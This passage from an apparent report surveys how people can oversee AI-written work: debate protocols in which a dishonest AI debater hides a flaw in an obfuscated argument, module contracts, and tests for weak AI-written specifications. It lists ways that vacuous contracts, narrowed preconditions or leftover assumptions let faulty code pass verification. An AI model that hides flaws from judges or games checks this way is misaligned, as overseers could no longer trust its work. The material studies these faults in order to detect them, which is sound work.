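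In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe running into this problem in 2020 while testing debate as a way to supervise AI systems. In a debate, two AI systems defend different answers to a question too hard for the human judge. They break their arguments into smaller and smaller claims, each time focusing on one they dispute, until they reach one the judge can decide directly. Like a local check, this spares the judge from reading the whole argument. Barnes and Christiano used people as debaters and found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which they call an obfuscated argument.

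Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick mathematical test proves that it has factors other than 1 and itself, but finding them is so hard that similar numbers protect encrypted messages. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the range from 2 to its square root into a million intervals, and claims of each one that it contains no factor. Since RSA-2048 is the product of two large primes, exactly one of the claims about intervals is false. The honest opponent knows this but can't say which without factoring the number. If the judge picks an interval at random, the claim about it is almost certainly true.

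Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate in practice, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this form. They were more worried about the physics questions in their experiments. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could answer any of these questions with an argument that looked just like an honest one. The debater picks a claim that would be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, assumes it in order to support the answer, and then repeats the process. After enough repetitions, the argument rests on several substantial falsehoods, and neither side knows which claims are false.

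Honest arguments can be just as long and fragile. In one honest argument about physics, the debaters had made about 30 claims after expanding less than half of the tree. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. A judge who rejects every long argument that one error would invalidate will also reject honest arguments of that kind.

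Formal proof avoids the problem because a verifier checks every step and catches a false one wherever it occurs. Informal work needs another approach. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of debate in which the honest side no longer has to find the flaw.

1. One AI system, the prover, makes a claim and divides it into subclaims that would together establish it.
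2. The other, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true, alone and in combination with the others.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and may argue that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat these steps with that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

At each level, the rules compare the estimator's probability for a claim with what the probabilities of its subclaims imply or, at the lowest level, with the human verdict. Apart from a small initial reward for agreeing with the estimator's first guess, the prover gains only by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors.

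Suppose the dishonest prover divides the possible factors of RSA-2048 into ten intervals. The estimator can answer that exactly one interval contains a factor, and that each has a 90% chance of containing none. These probabilities are consistent with the original claim being false. To gain an advantage, the prover would have to know for which interval 90% is too high or too low, which requires knowing roughly where the factor is. Without that knowledge, the prover gains almost nothing, and the false argument fails even though nobody has found the flaw.

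An honest prover can win only if its argument is what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. In their example, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong at once to overturn the majority. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, however many studies there are. But if a proof has a hundred necessary steps, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the proof contains an error could be as high as 100%. Repeatedly splitting the steps in half doesn't help, because the chance of error can double at each level.

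A program is more like the proof than the collection of studies, since one bad module can break it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a prover could supply many tests for code it has written, so that the case for the code doesn't depend on any single test. Those tests may be persuasive evidence against common faults, but probably less so against a fault that appears only with a rare input.

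Their guarantee has other conditions. The honest prover must be able to answer every subclaim that might come up, so an expert hunch that resists explanation doesn't qualify. Each claim must have only a few subclaims, because each additional one multiplies the bound on the estimator's work by about eight. The theorem also shows only that a good enough estimator exists. The proof constructs one by a procedure that nobody could run, since each step would require the true answers. (An earlier version had an error in the main theorem, which came from the definition of stability. The revision of July 2026 corrects it.)

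For a reviewer, the most important limit is that the guarantee holds on average over many questions. The guarantee means that training would reward a prover for correct answers, but it doesn't certify any particular answer. A company deciding whether to accept one safety analysis would still need another reason to trust it.

The estimator can still defeat false unstable arguments on average, but true unstable arguments lose too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest that in future protocols, AI systems supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims, where the conclusion depends on every step, and use debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. Neither method would help with a correct informal argument that depends on every step but that no machine can check.

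## Do interfaces stay small as a system grows?

The amount of reading, n(b + s + ds), grows in proportion to the number of modules only if contracts stay short and each module uses a limited number of others. Programs also change after their first review. If changing one contract usually forces changes in many others, reviewers have to recheck modules that nobody meant to change, and local checks save much less work.

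### Two ways to divide one program

How far a change spreads depends partly on where programmers put the boundaries between modules. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two ways of dividing a program that indexes titles. The program repeatedly moves the first word of each title to the end, so "Pride and Prejudice" also gives "and Prejudice Pride" and "Prejudice Pride and". It then prints all the versions in alphabetical order, so a reader can find a title under any of its words.

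One way to divide the program is by processing step. An input module stores the titles in memory, packing four characters into each machine word. A shift module makes a table of where each shifted version starts, a sorting module puts the table in order, and an output module prints the result. A control module runs the others in turn. Parnas thought most programmers would divide the program roughly this way.

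The other division hides one design decision in each module. Only the storage module depends on how the characters are arranged in memory. Other modules call its functions, such as `CHAR(r,w,c)`, which returns character c of word w in line r. The shift module has similar functions for the shifted versions, and its interface doesn't reveal whether it stores those versions or computes them on request.

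Parnas then considered five decisions that a programmer might later want to change.

| Change | Modules affected, divided by steps | Modules affected, divided by hidden decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Use a new input format | 1 | 1 |
| Keep some lines outside main memory | All 5 | 1 |
| Pack the characters differently | All 5 | 1 |
| Store the shifted versions in full | 3 | 1 |
| Sort gradually instead of all at once | At least 2 | 1 |

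The two versions would have very different contracts, even though they can use the same algorithms and might be identical once assembled into machine code. In the division by steps, a contract for the sorting module would have to describe the packed characters, the marker at the end of each word and the layout of two tables. In the other division, a contract for `CHAR` takes a line or two and stays the same when the packing changes.

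Parnas later decided that even the better version guaranteed too much. The shift module's specification fixed the order of the shifted versions, although its callers didn't need one. This ruled out a module that produced them in alphabetical order, which would have made sorting them afterward unnecessary.

The program is small enough for a good programmer to write in a week or two, and Parnas picked the five changes, so the table can't show how often real changes stay inside one module. But it does show a weakness in the proposal to require contracts from AI systems. Every module in either version could have a precise contract, so both versions would meet the requirement. A company that wants later reviews to stay small would also have to judge how the system is divided into modules.

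### How far changes can spread in real software

Carliss Baldwin, Alan MacCormack and John Rusnak measured how far changes could spread in large programs. They treated one file as depending on another if it called a function there or used the other file in certain other ways, and then followed these links through any number of steps. The propagation cost is the average share of a system's files that a change to one file could affect.

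Suppose file A uses B and C, B uses D, C uses E, and E uses F. A change to F could affect F, E, C and A, which are four of the six files, while a change to A affects only A. The propagation cost, the average share of files that a change to one file could affect, is 42%, although no file uses more than two others directly.

In *Hidden Structure*, Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak (2014) applied the method to 1,286 releases of 17 applications. Most releases had one dominant group of files, the Core, in which every file depends directly or indirectly on every other. In an early version of the Mozilla browser suite, the Core contained 561 files, a third of the system. Another 448 files depended on it, so a change to any Core file could reach 1,009 files, or about 60% of the system. Changes to the 225 files that the Core depended on could spread at least as far. The propagation cost was therefore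 at least 27%.

A large commercial system in the same study had only 3.5% of its files in the Core. Yet direct coupling, by a standard measure, was similar in the two systems, at 5.39 for Mozilla and 4.86 for the commercial one. Both therefore had a small d in the reading formula. Limiting direct dependencies keeps the first review short, but apparently doesn't stop later changes from spreading.

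These figures count every path along which a change could spread, but a change doesn't spread past a contract that the new implementation still meets. The propagation cost is therefore closer to a worst case, in which every change alters a contract, than to a forecast of review time. It may also understate how far some changes spread, because it counts links such as function calls and would miss the link between two files that compete for the same processor.

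The Core is also easy to overlook. Baldwin and colleagues found that its files were often scattered across different directories, so a reviewer who went through a system one directory at a time might never notice how closely the files depend on each other.

It seems a system can be large without having a large Core. Systems that did the same job had Cores of very different sizes, and open, distributed organisations tended to produce smaller ones than closed teams working in one place. The sample wasn't random, so this may not hold in general. But *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, 2006) followed Mozilla through a deliberate redesign, which made it more modular than before and more modular than Linux. Developers can reduce how far changes spread, although they may have to reorganise a working system to do it.

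### Trying every way to split a system

A computer could search for good boundaries by trying them all. Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008) did this on a small scale in *Breaking up is hard to do*. They took a set of systems and considered every way of dividing each one into two parts. The number of divisions grows quickly with the number of tasks, and a system with ten tasks has 511.

A program learned the assumption for each division. The researchers used two verifiers to compare the resources needed to check the parts with those needed to check the whole system. They then added more copies of the repeated tasks to find out whether checking by parts would work on systems too large to check whole.

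Splitting the system let the researchers verify a larger system in only a few cases, and even then it was only a few sizes larger. They called the results discouraging. They had tried every two-way split, so a poor choice among those splits couldn't explain the result.

Splitting a system into two parts saves effort only if the assumption about one part is much simpler than the part itself. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998), in *You assume, we guarantee*, found that success depends critically on building suitable abstraction modules, which are simplified stand-ins for real ones. In Parnas's index, `CHAR` is simple because someone looked for a boundary that would make it simple. An existing system may have no such boundary to find.

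The study doesn't settle the question for human review. It measured what verifiers could handle, and a verifier can search thousands of states that no person would examine. A split that doesn't reduce a verifier's work may still help a person who can't remember the whole system. The study also allowed only two parts, whereas Dardik and colleagues used more and then regrouped them, with the large gains on two-phase commit described earlier. Their method can stop once the components it has checked are enough to prove the property. A similar shortcut would help a human reviewer if a safety property depended on only five of a hundred modules.

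### When one contract forces another to change

Contracts also have to be compatible with each other, and an AI system that writes hundreds of them at once will get some wrong. Lin and colleagues identify three kinds of conflict between a caller and the function it calls (the callee). All three can occur in the earlier program that reverses an array.

| Conflict | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
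| The callee's postcondition is too weak | `reverse` guarantees nothing about the result, so `main` can't prove that it gets [3, 2, 1] | `reverse` guarantees the reversed order |
| The callee's precondition is too strong | `swap` requires i to be at least j, but `reverse` calls it with i smaller than j | `swap` drops the requirement |
| The caller's precondition is too weak | `reverse` requires only that n is not negative, so it can't prove that it gives `swap` valid positions | `reverse` also requires valid positions |

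When a callee has to guarantee more or require less, its other callers can keep their proofs under Meyer's substitution rule. The callee itself needs a new proof, and the functions it calls may also have to guarantee more or require less. For example, `reverse` can't guarantee the reversed order unless `swap` guarantees that two elements change places.

When a caller has to strengthen its own precondition, the functions that call it must meet the new condition. Every function that calls `reverse` must now show that the positions are valid. A function that can't show this has to add the condition to its own precondition, and its callers then have to meet it too.

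Repairs can also spread from a caller down to a function, then back up to its other callers. Suppose `main` needs a stronger guarantee from a function that can provide it only by requiring more of its callers. All the other callers must then meet the new requirement, even though they don't need the stronger guarantee. In the worst case, one missing condition could lead to changes throughout the call graph.

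In VERDICT, Lin and colleagues' system, the functions' agents send these repairs to each other as messages. Only a function's own agent may change its contract. An agent can request a stronger postcondition or a weaker precondition from a callee's agent. When an agent publishes a new contract, the callers' agents recheck their proofs. The process ends when no messages remain or the agents have used up their allotted rounds.

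In tests on two parts of the X.509 certificate parser, with 20 and 53 functions, agents sent their callees an average of 28 requests, not counting changes that travelled up the call chain. That is fewer than one per function, so most contracts did not set off long chains of requests. But the verifier could prove 99.7% of the conditions that came from the agents' contracts with these requests, and only 81% without them. Four programs with shorter call chains needed hardly any requests.

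The parser times show how the work grew. These runs used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The last column covers the conditions that came from the agents' own contracts and loop annotations.

| Program | Functions | Lines | Longest call chain | Agents at once, at most | Minutes | Conditions proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller part of the parser | 20 | 1,635 | 8 | 8 | 22 | 100% |
| Larger part of the parser | 53 | 2,025 | 10 | 8 | 43 | 99.2% |
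| Whole parser | 210 | 20,423 | 16 | 16 | 339 | 90.6% |

Whether this growth is better or worse than linear depends on what is counted. The whole parser has ten times as many lines as the larger part and took about eight times as long. But it has only four times as many functions, and twice as many agents could work on it at once. Three programs with such different structures aren't enough to establish a growth law. The share of conditions proved also fell as the programs grew, so the longest run was the least complete.

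Call chain length seems to matter more than the number of functions. Another program, with 55 functions but no call chain longer than three, took 12 minutes, while the part of the parser with 53 functions took 43 minutes. The 55-function program was also shorter, which may explain some of the difference.

Adding agents gave further evidence of this. With 32 agents instead of one, the larger part of the parser took 21 minutes instead of 150, making it seven times faster. The first round of work alone was 19 times faster, but the agents then spent much of the saved time repairing contracts that didn't fit. The program with short call chains was 12 times faster overall.

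These times all measure machine work, not how long a person would take to read the results. The proofs cover only run-time errors, not full correctness. A person who approves contracts while the agents are still working may have to reread many of them, but can read each one just once by waiting until the contracts have settled.

Lin and colleagues point out that the most closely connected functions cause the most renegotiation. They suggest giving one agent a group of such functions, with contracts only at the edge of the group. Fewer contracts would then have to fit together, but each agent would have to handle more code at once. The best group size is still an open question, both for AI agents and for the programmers Parnas wrote about.

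### How long contracts become

Stable contracts still save little reading if they are nearly as long as the code. seL4, an operating system kernel, is one of the best-known verified programs. Klein and colleagues reported in *seL4* (2009) that it had about 8,700 lines of C, a top-level specification of 4,900 lines and roughly 200,000 lines of proof. A reviewer who trusts the proof checker can skip the proof. But the specification is 56% as long as the code, close to the 61% for OSFoundry's much newer, unverified operating system.

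The comparison is rough, because one specification is in formal logic and the other is mostly in English. Operating systems are also dense programs in which small details affect users, so a web shop might need far less specification per line. Still, neither system's ratio of specification to code is close to the one-tenth that the reading examples assumed.

seL4 also shows how much one change can cost. The developers added a new kind of single-use permission, which took less than 5% of the code. The addition broke properties on which proofs throughout the kernel relied. Verifying the kernel again took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. Most of this was work on proofs, which AI systems might now do much faster, but a person would still have to review any part of the specification that changed.

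Contracts might be shorter if they guaranteed only what callers use. A 2026 experiment used Frama-C-Problems, a collection of small C programs, to test how much such contracts leave out. A tool inferred contracts just strong enough for the calling code, then tried to tighten them, but for most functions it couldn't.

Stopping early saves effort in writing contracts and loses almost nothing. It may not save much reading time, though. If the contracts that callers need are already as tight as the tool can make them, leaving out unused guarantees probably won't shorten them much. Large libraries might be different, because a typical caller uses only a small part of what they do. A better tool might also have found tighter contracts.

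Callers can also help a tool find the right contract. *FM-AGENT* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) describes a system that works out what each function should do from how its callers use it. In one example, from a C compiler that Claude Code wrote, a function that recognises keywords first checked whether a word began with one of 16 letters, and so rejected `nullptr`. A contract derived from the function's own code included this mistake as a rule, but the one derived from its callers required the function to recognise all keywords, which exposed the bug.

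FM-Agent handled systems of up to 143,000 lines within two days each and found 522 new bugs, although the developers had already tested the systems. Because language models do the reasoning, it can't prove that no bugs remain. It merges the expectations of all of a function's callers, so a widely used function could end up with a long contract, and a new caller that needs a stronger guarantee can change that contract.

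A contract can be much shorter if it has to hold for only one caller. Uppar, Muhammad and colleagues call this a contextual contract in *Verification Modulo Tested Library Contracts* (2026). In their example, a program puts only positive numbers into a set and later checks whether the set contains a certain negative number. For this program, the membership function needs only a one-line contract guaranteeing that it answers "no" for every negative number. A contract that also holds for other programs would have to require that every inserted number is positive, and would need an invariant about everything in the set.

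The single line is easier to review, but it makes the library's contract depend on the program that uses the library. If a developer changes that program to also insert −5, the contract becomes false even though the library hasn't changed. Uppar and colleagues test library contracts instead of proving them. They warn that a false contextual contract is more likely to pass, because the tests only use the library as this one program does. Ten programs that share a library may need ten such contracts, and each has to be checked again whenever its program changes.

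## Does the contract say what its reader wants?

A verifier proves that code meets its contract, but it can't tell whether the contract describes what the user wanted. Take a contract for a function that sorts a list a and returns a list b:

```
sort(a) returns b
  ensures  b[i] <= b[i+1]  for every i from 0 to length(b)-2
```

A function that always returns an empty list meets this contract, since an empty list has no neighbouring elements in the wrong order. Many readers would miss this and accept the contract, because it requires the result to be in ascending order.

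Requiring b to be as long as a doesn't help much, because the function could return a list of zeros. If every element of b must also occur in a, the function can't return the zeros, but it could still turn [3, 1, 2] into [1, 1, 1]. The missing requirement is that b rearranges a, meaning each value occurs exactly as often in b as in a. With that clause, [3, 1, 2] can only become [1, 2, 3].

Now suppose an AI system writes a version of `sort` that loses repeated values, so that [3, 1, 3] becomes [1, 3]. The verifier rejects it under the full contract. Any one of these changes would get it accepted:

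| Fault | Example | What else would pass |
|---|---|---|
| A postcondition that is always true | The result has zero or more elements | Any function that returns a list |
| A precondition no caller can meet | The input has fewer than zero elements | Any function at all |
| A precondition narrowed until the bug disappears | The input has no repeated values | Functions that mishandle repeated values in other ways |
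| A contract inferred from the faulty code | The result has each value from the input once, in order | Only functions that lose repeated values |
| An unproved assumption in the proof | The proof assumes that the result rearranges the input | Any function that returns an ordered list |

Checking a caller can expose a contract that guarantees too little or requires too much, as with `swap` and `reverse`. These faults are therefore most dangerous in the top-level specification, which has no caller above it, and in library functions whose callers don't exist yet.

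### How often AI-written specifications go wrong

In *VeriBench*, Miranda, Daruru and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems Python programs and asked them to write Lean versions, theorems about how each program should behave, and proofs of those theorems. The researchers then compared the systems' theorems with human-curated reference theorems. A Lean file type-checks if its definitions and statements are well formed, even if proofs are missing.

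| System | Files that type-check | Own theorems proved | Equivalence with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 100% | 24% | 0.102 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 100% | 11% | 0.098 |
| One call to Sonnet 4.6, without tools | 31% | 28% | 0.105 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (on a different set of tasks) | 21% | 4% | 0.156 |
| Leanstral v2, a model specialised in Lean | 29% | 7% | 0.058 |

The last column is an average rating, not the share of theorems that were right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated each set of theorems three times, from 0 to 10, for how close it was to the reference. Each set's score is the median rating divided by 10.

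The evidence that such ratings match human judgement is moderate and indirect. Five people rated 75 items, and GPT-5.3-Codex, rather than the Sonnet judge, rated the same ones. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.61, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but their rankings of the items had a correlation of only 0.38. Miranda and colleagues did not calibrate the Sonnet judge against the human ratings. The people also used a more lenient standard, giving full credit to theorems stronger than the reference, while the Sonnet judge looked for equivalence.

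The reference theorems have gaps too. Only about 57% have complete proofs. In a simplified example, the reference for a function that returns the larger of two numbers has two theorems: the order of the inputs doesn't matter, and the larger of a number and itself is that number. Both are also true of a function that returns the smaller number. An AI system that stated the correct, stronger theorem could lose points for not matching. The scores therefore show that these systems rarely stated the same theorems as the curators, but they don't measure how often the systems' theorems were wrong. The models are also older than the ones Epoch AI tried on its office tasks.

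*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) provides firmer evidence, because a verifier can recheck each of its verdicts. The paper calls a specification weak if it allows two different outputs for the same permitted input, and strong if it allows exactly one. It applies this test to specifications from *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026), which were made by having Claude translate programming puzzles into Dafny. Among files with a single function, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong, or 70%, were weak.

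One of the puzzles is to find how many rungs someone must add to a ladder so that no step is too long. The specification required only that the answer be at least 0, so a function that always returns 0 would pass. Silva and colleagues inspected a sample of ten puzzles and found that five of the specifications labelled strong had no postcondition.

The 70% probably overstates the problem for AI-written specifications in general, because Silva and colleagues had to exclude functions that Dafny couldn't verify, and weak specifications are easier to verify than strong ones.

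Some researchers already avoid specifications of this kind. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, a 2026 study of how well AI systems write verified Lean code, leaves out six groups of benchmark problems because their specifications were machine-translated from informal sources or came partly from code scraped from GitHub.

Experts make these mistakes too. Zeng and colleagues rechecked 50 expert-written examples in an older Dafny collection. Counting problems found in an earlier review, they reported faults in the specification or the code of 14 examples, and managed to repair only eight. Silva and colleagues also cite the tool IronSpec, which found ten specification bugs in six verified systems. Each bug would have let an incorrect program pass.

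### Testing whether a contract is too weak

Silva and colleagues' tool, DafnyCert, tries to prove that a contract is strong and, if it can't, looks for evidence that the contract is weak.

1. The tool writes a small test function that calls the original function twice on the same input and claims that the two results are equal. By the call rule, the verifier knows only what the contract guarantees about each result. If it can still prove the claim, the contract allows only one output.
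2. If that proof fails, the tool makes changes to the function's body, such as swapping two elements or returning a default value. It keeps the versions that the verifier still accepts under the same contract.
3. The tool runs the original and the changed versions on sample inputs. If any outputs differ, the contract is weak, and the changed version and the input together are the evidence.

For the ladder puzzle, the tool replaced the function's whole body with `result := 0`. Then it found a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1. The original returned 462 and the replacement returned 0, yet both met the contract.

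The tool settled 91% of 3,910 functions by itself. A Claude agent settled almost all the rest, at about 27 cents per function. Nobody has to trust the agent, because the same validator checks its evidence. These were small benchmark problems, and Silva and colleagues expect industrial code to be harder.

A strong contract can still be wrong. A contract that requires descending order allows exactly one result for each list of numbers, so it would pass the test even if the user wanted ascending order. Silva and colleagues found a real specification that allowed only one behaviour, which was not the one the task described.

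A weak contract can also be right. If `sort` arranges payments by date, two payments on the same day can go in either order, and the user may not care which comes first. Specifying the order would make the contract longer and rule out good implementations, as Parnas found when the shift module's specification fixed an order that no caller needed. The tool can show that a contract leaves a choice open, but a person has to decide whether that choice matters.

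The method also doesn't cover randomised functions, which can return different outputs for the same input even when the contract has no fault. It tries to detect impossible preconditions by checking whether the verifier can prove a contradiction from them, but it can miss some.

### Comparing two specifications

Another test is to have two writers specify the same function separately and then try to prove that their specifications are equivalent. *Clever* (2025) uses this idea to evaluate AI systems. A system writes a Lean specification from an English description, and the benchmark requires a proof that it is equivalent to a reference specification.

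The reference specifications are logical statements that a computer can't run, so a system can't simply copy them into its program. Copying the program into the contract is also a danger, because a contract that repeats the body of a function is strong and easy to prove but includes every bug in the body.

Early models solved one of the 161 problems in full. According to Miranda and colleagues, Claude Code has since solved nearly all of them with compiler feedback. The researchers who tested it also found bugs in some of the benchmark's specifications and programs. A company could use the same method on a top-level specification by having two versions written and asking a person to settle the differences. However, two versions from the same model may contain the same misreading. If both define "sort by date" as oldest first, the proof of equivalence will succeed even if the user meant newest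 first.

### Learning from callers and counterexamples

*Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that, like FM-Agent, infers a function's contract from its callers as well as its body. The system examines what callers pass in, what they check before the call and how they use the result.

A language model proposes each contract, and a bounded model checker tests it by searching all runs up to a chosen length. One example function, `read_u32`, reads four bytes from memory at a given address without checking that all four are available.

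1. The model first proposes the precondition that the address is not null.
2. The checker finds a counterexample, a valid address with fewer than four readable bytes after it.
3. The system looks for a caller that could produce this input. It finds none, because the callers check the length of their data first.
4. The model strengthens the precondition to require four readable bytes, and the checker accepts the function.
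5. From then on, every caller has to prove the stronger precondition.

The third step helps distinguish a missing precondition from a bug. If a caller could supply the short input, adding a precondition would not remove the fault, so the system tries to reproduce the failure by running the program. It also does not count a check as a success if the checker had no conditions to test.

This protects only against the callers in the program. `read_u32` is a public function, so another program could still call it with two bytes and read memory it shouldn't. Sun and colleagues point out that whether this is a security flaw depends on what the library's authors intended callers to do. That intent may not be clear from the code, and AI-written code makes this problem more common, because language models often leave such safety conditions to the callers.

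### Assumptions left in the proof

Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, treats any statement written after `assume` as true. This is useful while a proof is unfinished, but each assumption left in is a gap in the proof. In *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026) tried to close these gaps in proofs about doubly linked lists, in which each element links to the next and previous elements.

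Working with Claude, they reduced the number of `assume` statements from 75 to 11, mostly by recording more facts in the contracts and adding lemmas. Claude could not prove the last 11, which concerned how following the links relates to the order of the elements. The work took long stretches of computing, and a person had to point out things Claude had omitted.

They then turned their lessons into written instructions for AI agents. Under one rule, an agent may not weaken a specification to hide a bug and must instead report the bug with a counterexample. Results still varied widely. On one list implementation, a run with Codex took 10 minutes and left 46 `assume` statements, while two runs with a newer Claude model took 40 and 50 minutes and left none.

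Counting `assume` statements can understate how much a proof assumes, though. Proofs for two other implementations had no `assume` statements, but each relied on eight axioms, which Verus also accepts without proof. A reviewer's list of assumptions therefore has to include both `assume` statements and axioms.

Removing assumptions doesn't make a contract stronger either. Antoneac and colleagues rated the Codex run low on how precisely it specified order, because its contracts covered only which elements were in the list and which were at the ends. Such a contract would apparently let an insertion shuffle the middle of the list, even if every proof were complete.

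### Requirements that involve several calls

Contracts that seem adequate one at a time can be inadequate together. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a C library for linked lists. Its `list_length` function counts the elements using an integer that can't exceed 2,147,483,647, so its precondition excludes longer lists to avoid an error. Few users would object to this restriction.

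The contract for `list_push`, which adds an element, originally guaranteed only that some valid list would exist afterwards, and the code met it. But a program that created a list, added two numbers, removed one and read the length would fail its check, because nothing in the contracts implied that the list was still short. The revised contract guarantees the old list with the new element at the front. A similar change to the contract for removal lets the caller keep track of the length.

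A library may have no callers yet to expose such gaps. Li and colleagues' system, Accord, therefore writes an interface protocol, which describes the calls a user may make in each state of the library and what each call leaves in place for the next. The proof assistant Rocq checks that the function contracts support every permitted call. If the assumptions about outside functions hold, a program that follows the protocol can't cause a run-time error inside the library.

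A protocol that permitted no calls would be safe but useless. Accord guards against this by constructing a sample sequence that calls every function and proving that its conditions can be met.

People then compare the contracts and the protocol with the library's written requirements, once before Accord formalises the ordinary-language contracts and again at the end. They see which uses each precondition excludes, so they can judge whether the precondition is a reasonable duty for the caller or a way around a bug.

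This comparison exposed a fault in openHiTLS, a cryptographic library. A contract for part of the library allowed certain calls only in a particular order. People reviewing that restriction discovered that the code could read outside its permitted memory, and the library's developers have since fixed the fault. A proof covers only calls that meet the contract, so such a restriction can hide a bug.

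Li and colleagues estimate that human review took between ten minutes and eight hours for each of seven cases, which contained 259 functions in all. These times are encouraging, but the proofs established full functional correctness in only two cases. In the others, they mainly established memory safety, which is much easier to specify because its meaning hardly changes from one program to the next.

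### What is left for a person to judge

After all these tests, a person still has to decide whether the top-level specification matches what the user wants, whether the preconditions of public functions are reasonable, and whether the remaining assumptions are true. Miranda and colleagues write that "the verifier checks the answer; the human checks the question". They argue that checking the question is a better use of human attention because the question is much smaller than the answer, but they did not measure how well people judge it.

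A contract is easier to read than the code when the result is simpler to describe than the method. A contract for sorting a list of numbers, for example, needs only two clauses, that the output is in order and that it is a rearrangement of the input. These clauses stay the same whether the code is a ten-line loop or an optimised routine of several hundred lines.

The ladder puzzle is less favourable to contracts. The code adds up how many extra rungs each gap between rungs needs. A contract could repeat that calculation, but then it might also repeat any mistake in it. Or it could require that the number of new rungs is sufficient and that no smaller number would be. This is closer to what the user wants, but stating it in formal logic involves every possible way of placing the rungs. Many programmers would find the code's short loop easier to follow than that contract.

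People also miss what a contract leaves out, which may be harder to notice than an error in what it states. Human annotators judged whether each specification in an older collection of AI-written Dafny programs captured its task. Silva and colleagues' results imply that 19 of the 185 specifications the annotators labelled strong (about 10%) were weak. The programs were single functions, so a specification for a whole system would probably be harder to judge.

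Zeng and colleagues propose translating formal specifications back into ordinary language so that users can confirm them. In their test, Claude judged 83% of such translations correct. Even a correct translation can mislead the reader. "The function returns a list in ascending order" accurately describes the first contract for `sort`, but most people would assume that the list contains their data, which the contract doesn't require.

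Concrete examples may work better. To show that a contract is weak, DafnyCert gives an input and two outputs that the contract allows. Someone who can't read Dafny can still see that a ladder whose only rung is at height 463 needs more than zero new rungs if each step can be at most 1. This helps only when the contract allows more than one output. If a strong contract specifies the wrong behaviour, the tool has no second output to show, and the user would have to notice the mistake in the first one.

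## Do reviewers save time and still find the errors?

An engineer interviewed in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* estimated that manually reviewing AI-written code takes three to four times as long as generating it. This compares two phases of work on AI-written code, not work before and after AI. The same engineer estimated that two thirds of the time goes into refining specifications, so the team already does some of the work that a contract requirement would involve, and its reviews still take longer than generation. Both figures are one person's estimates, from a study of five practitioners.

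*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey, which asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries matching questions about how they review changes written by people and by AI systems.

| What reviewers say they do | Written by a person | Written by an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for clarification of difficult logic | 70.9% | 50.0% |
| Run or inspect the tests | 52.1% | 65.0% |
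| Rewrite some of the logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because they have reasoned through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block the change if they can't resolve a doubt in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |

About half (50.9%) also said they scrutinize AI-written code more strictly. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that even when the automated checks had passed, reviewers were less willing to accept AI-written changes without an explanation, for all eight types of change in the survey.

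Requests for clarification probably fall because reviewers have nobody good to ask. For AI-written changes, the questionnaire's only option for whom to ask was the person who had prompted the AI system, who may not know why the code works as it does. A contract could help because it states in writing what an author would otherwise have to explain. But reviewers may not believe a contract that an AI system wrote. One respondent commented, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code."

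People don't always review as carefully as they intend to. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh. Only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it, and 99.1% had at least once accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who read more carefully reported fewer such bugs. The researchers also observed and interviewed 14 developers, who said that checking the code took up much of the time they had saved by generating it.

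Evidence from actual reviews is mixed. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of their early 2024 rate on AI-assisted changes and to 46% on other changes. Reviewers may be paying less attention, although longer changes could also lower the rate. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) reports that AI-written changes received 1.39 times as many comments as human-written ones and 1.92 times as many objections that the author had to resolve. Developers then reverted the AI-written changes less often. In a company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), AI-written changes did not lead to disproportionately many later fixes, but the study's method of linking fixes to earlier changes was coarse.

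### Verified comments in Viverra

The Viverra system adds verified comments to AI-written programs. A language model writes a C program with assertions, which are conditions that should be true at particular points in the code. Model checkers test the assertions, and those that pass appear in the program as plain English comments marked as facts.

Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2026), in *VIVERRA*, tested whether the comments help people understand the code. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions with four answers each. One was about the order in which a program prints the members of a connected group of points in a network. For each question, one group of crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) saw the program with the comments, and another saw it without them. The workers, who held technology-related jobs, had three minutes each and completed 400 tasks in total.

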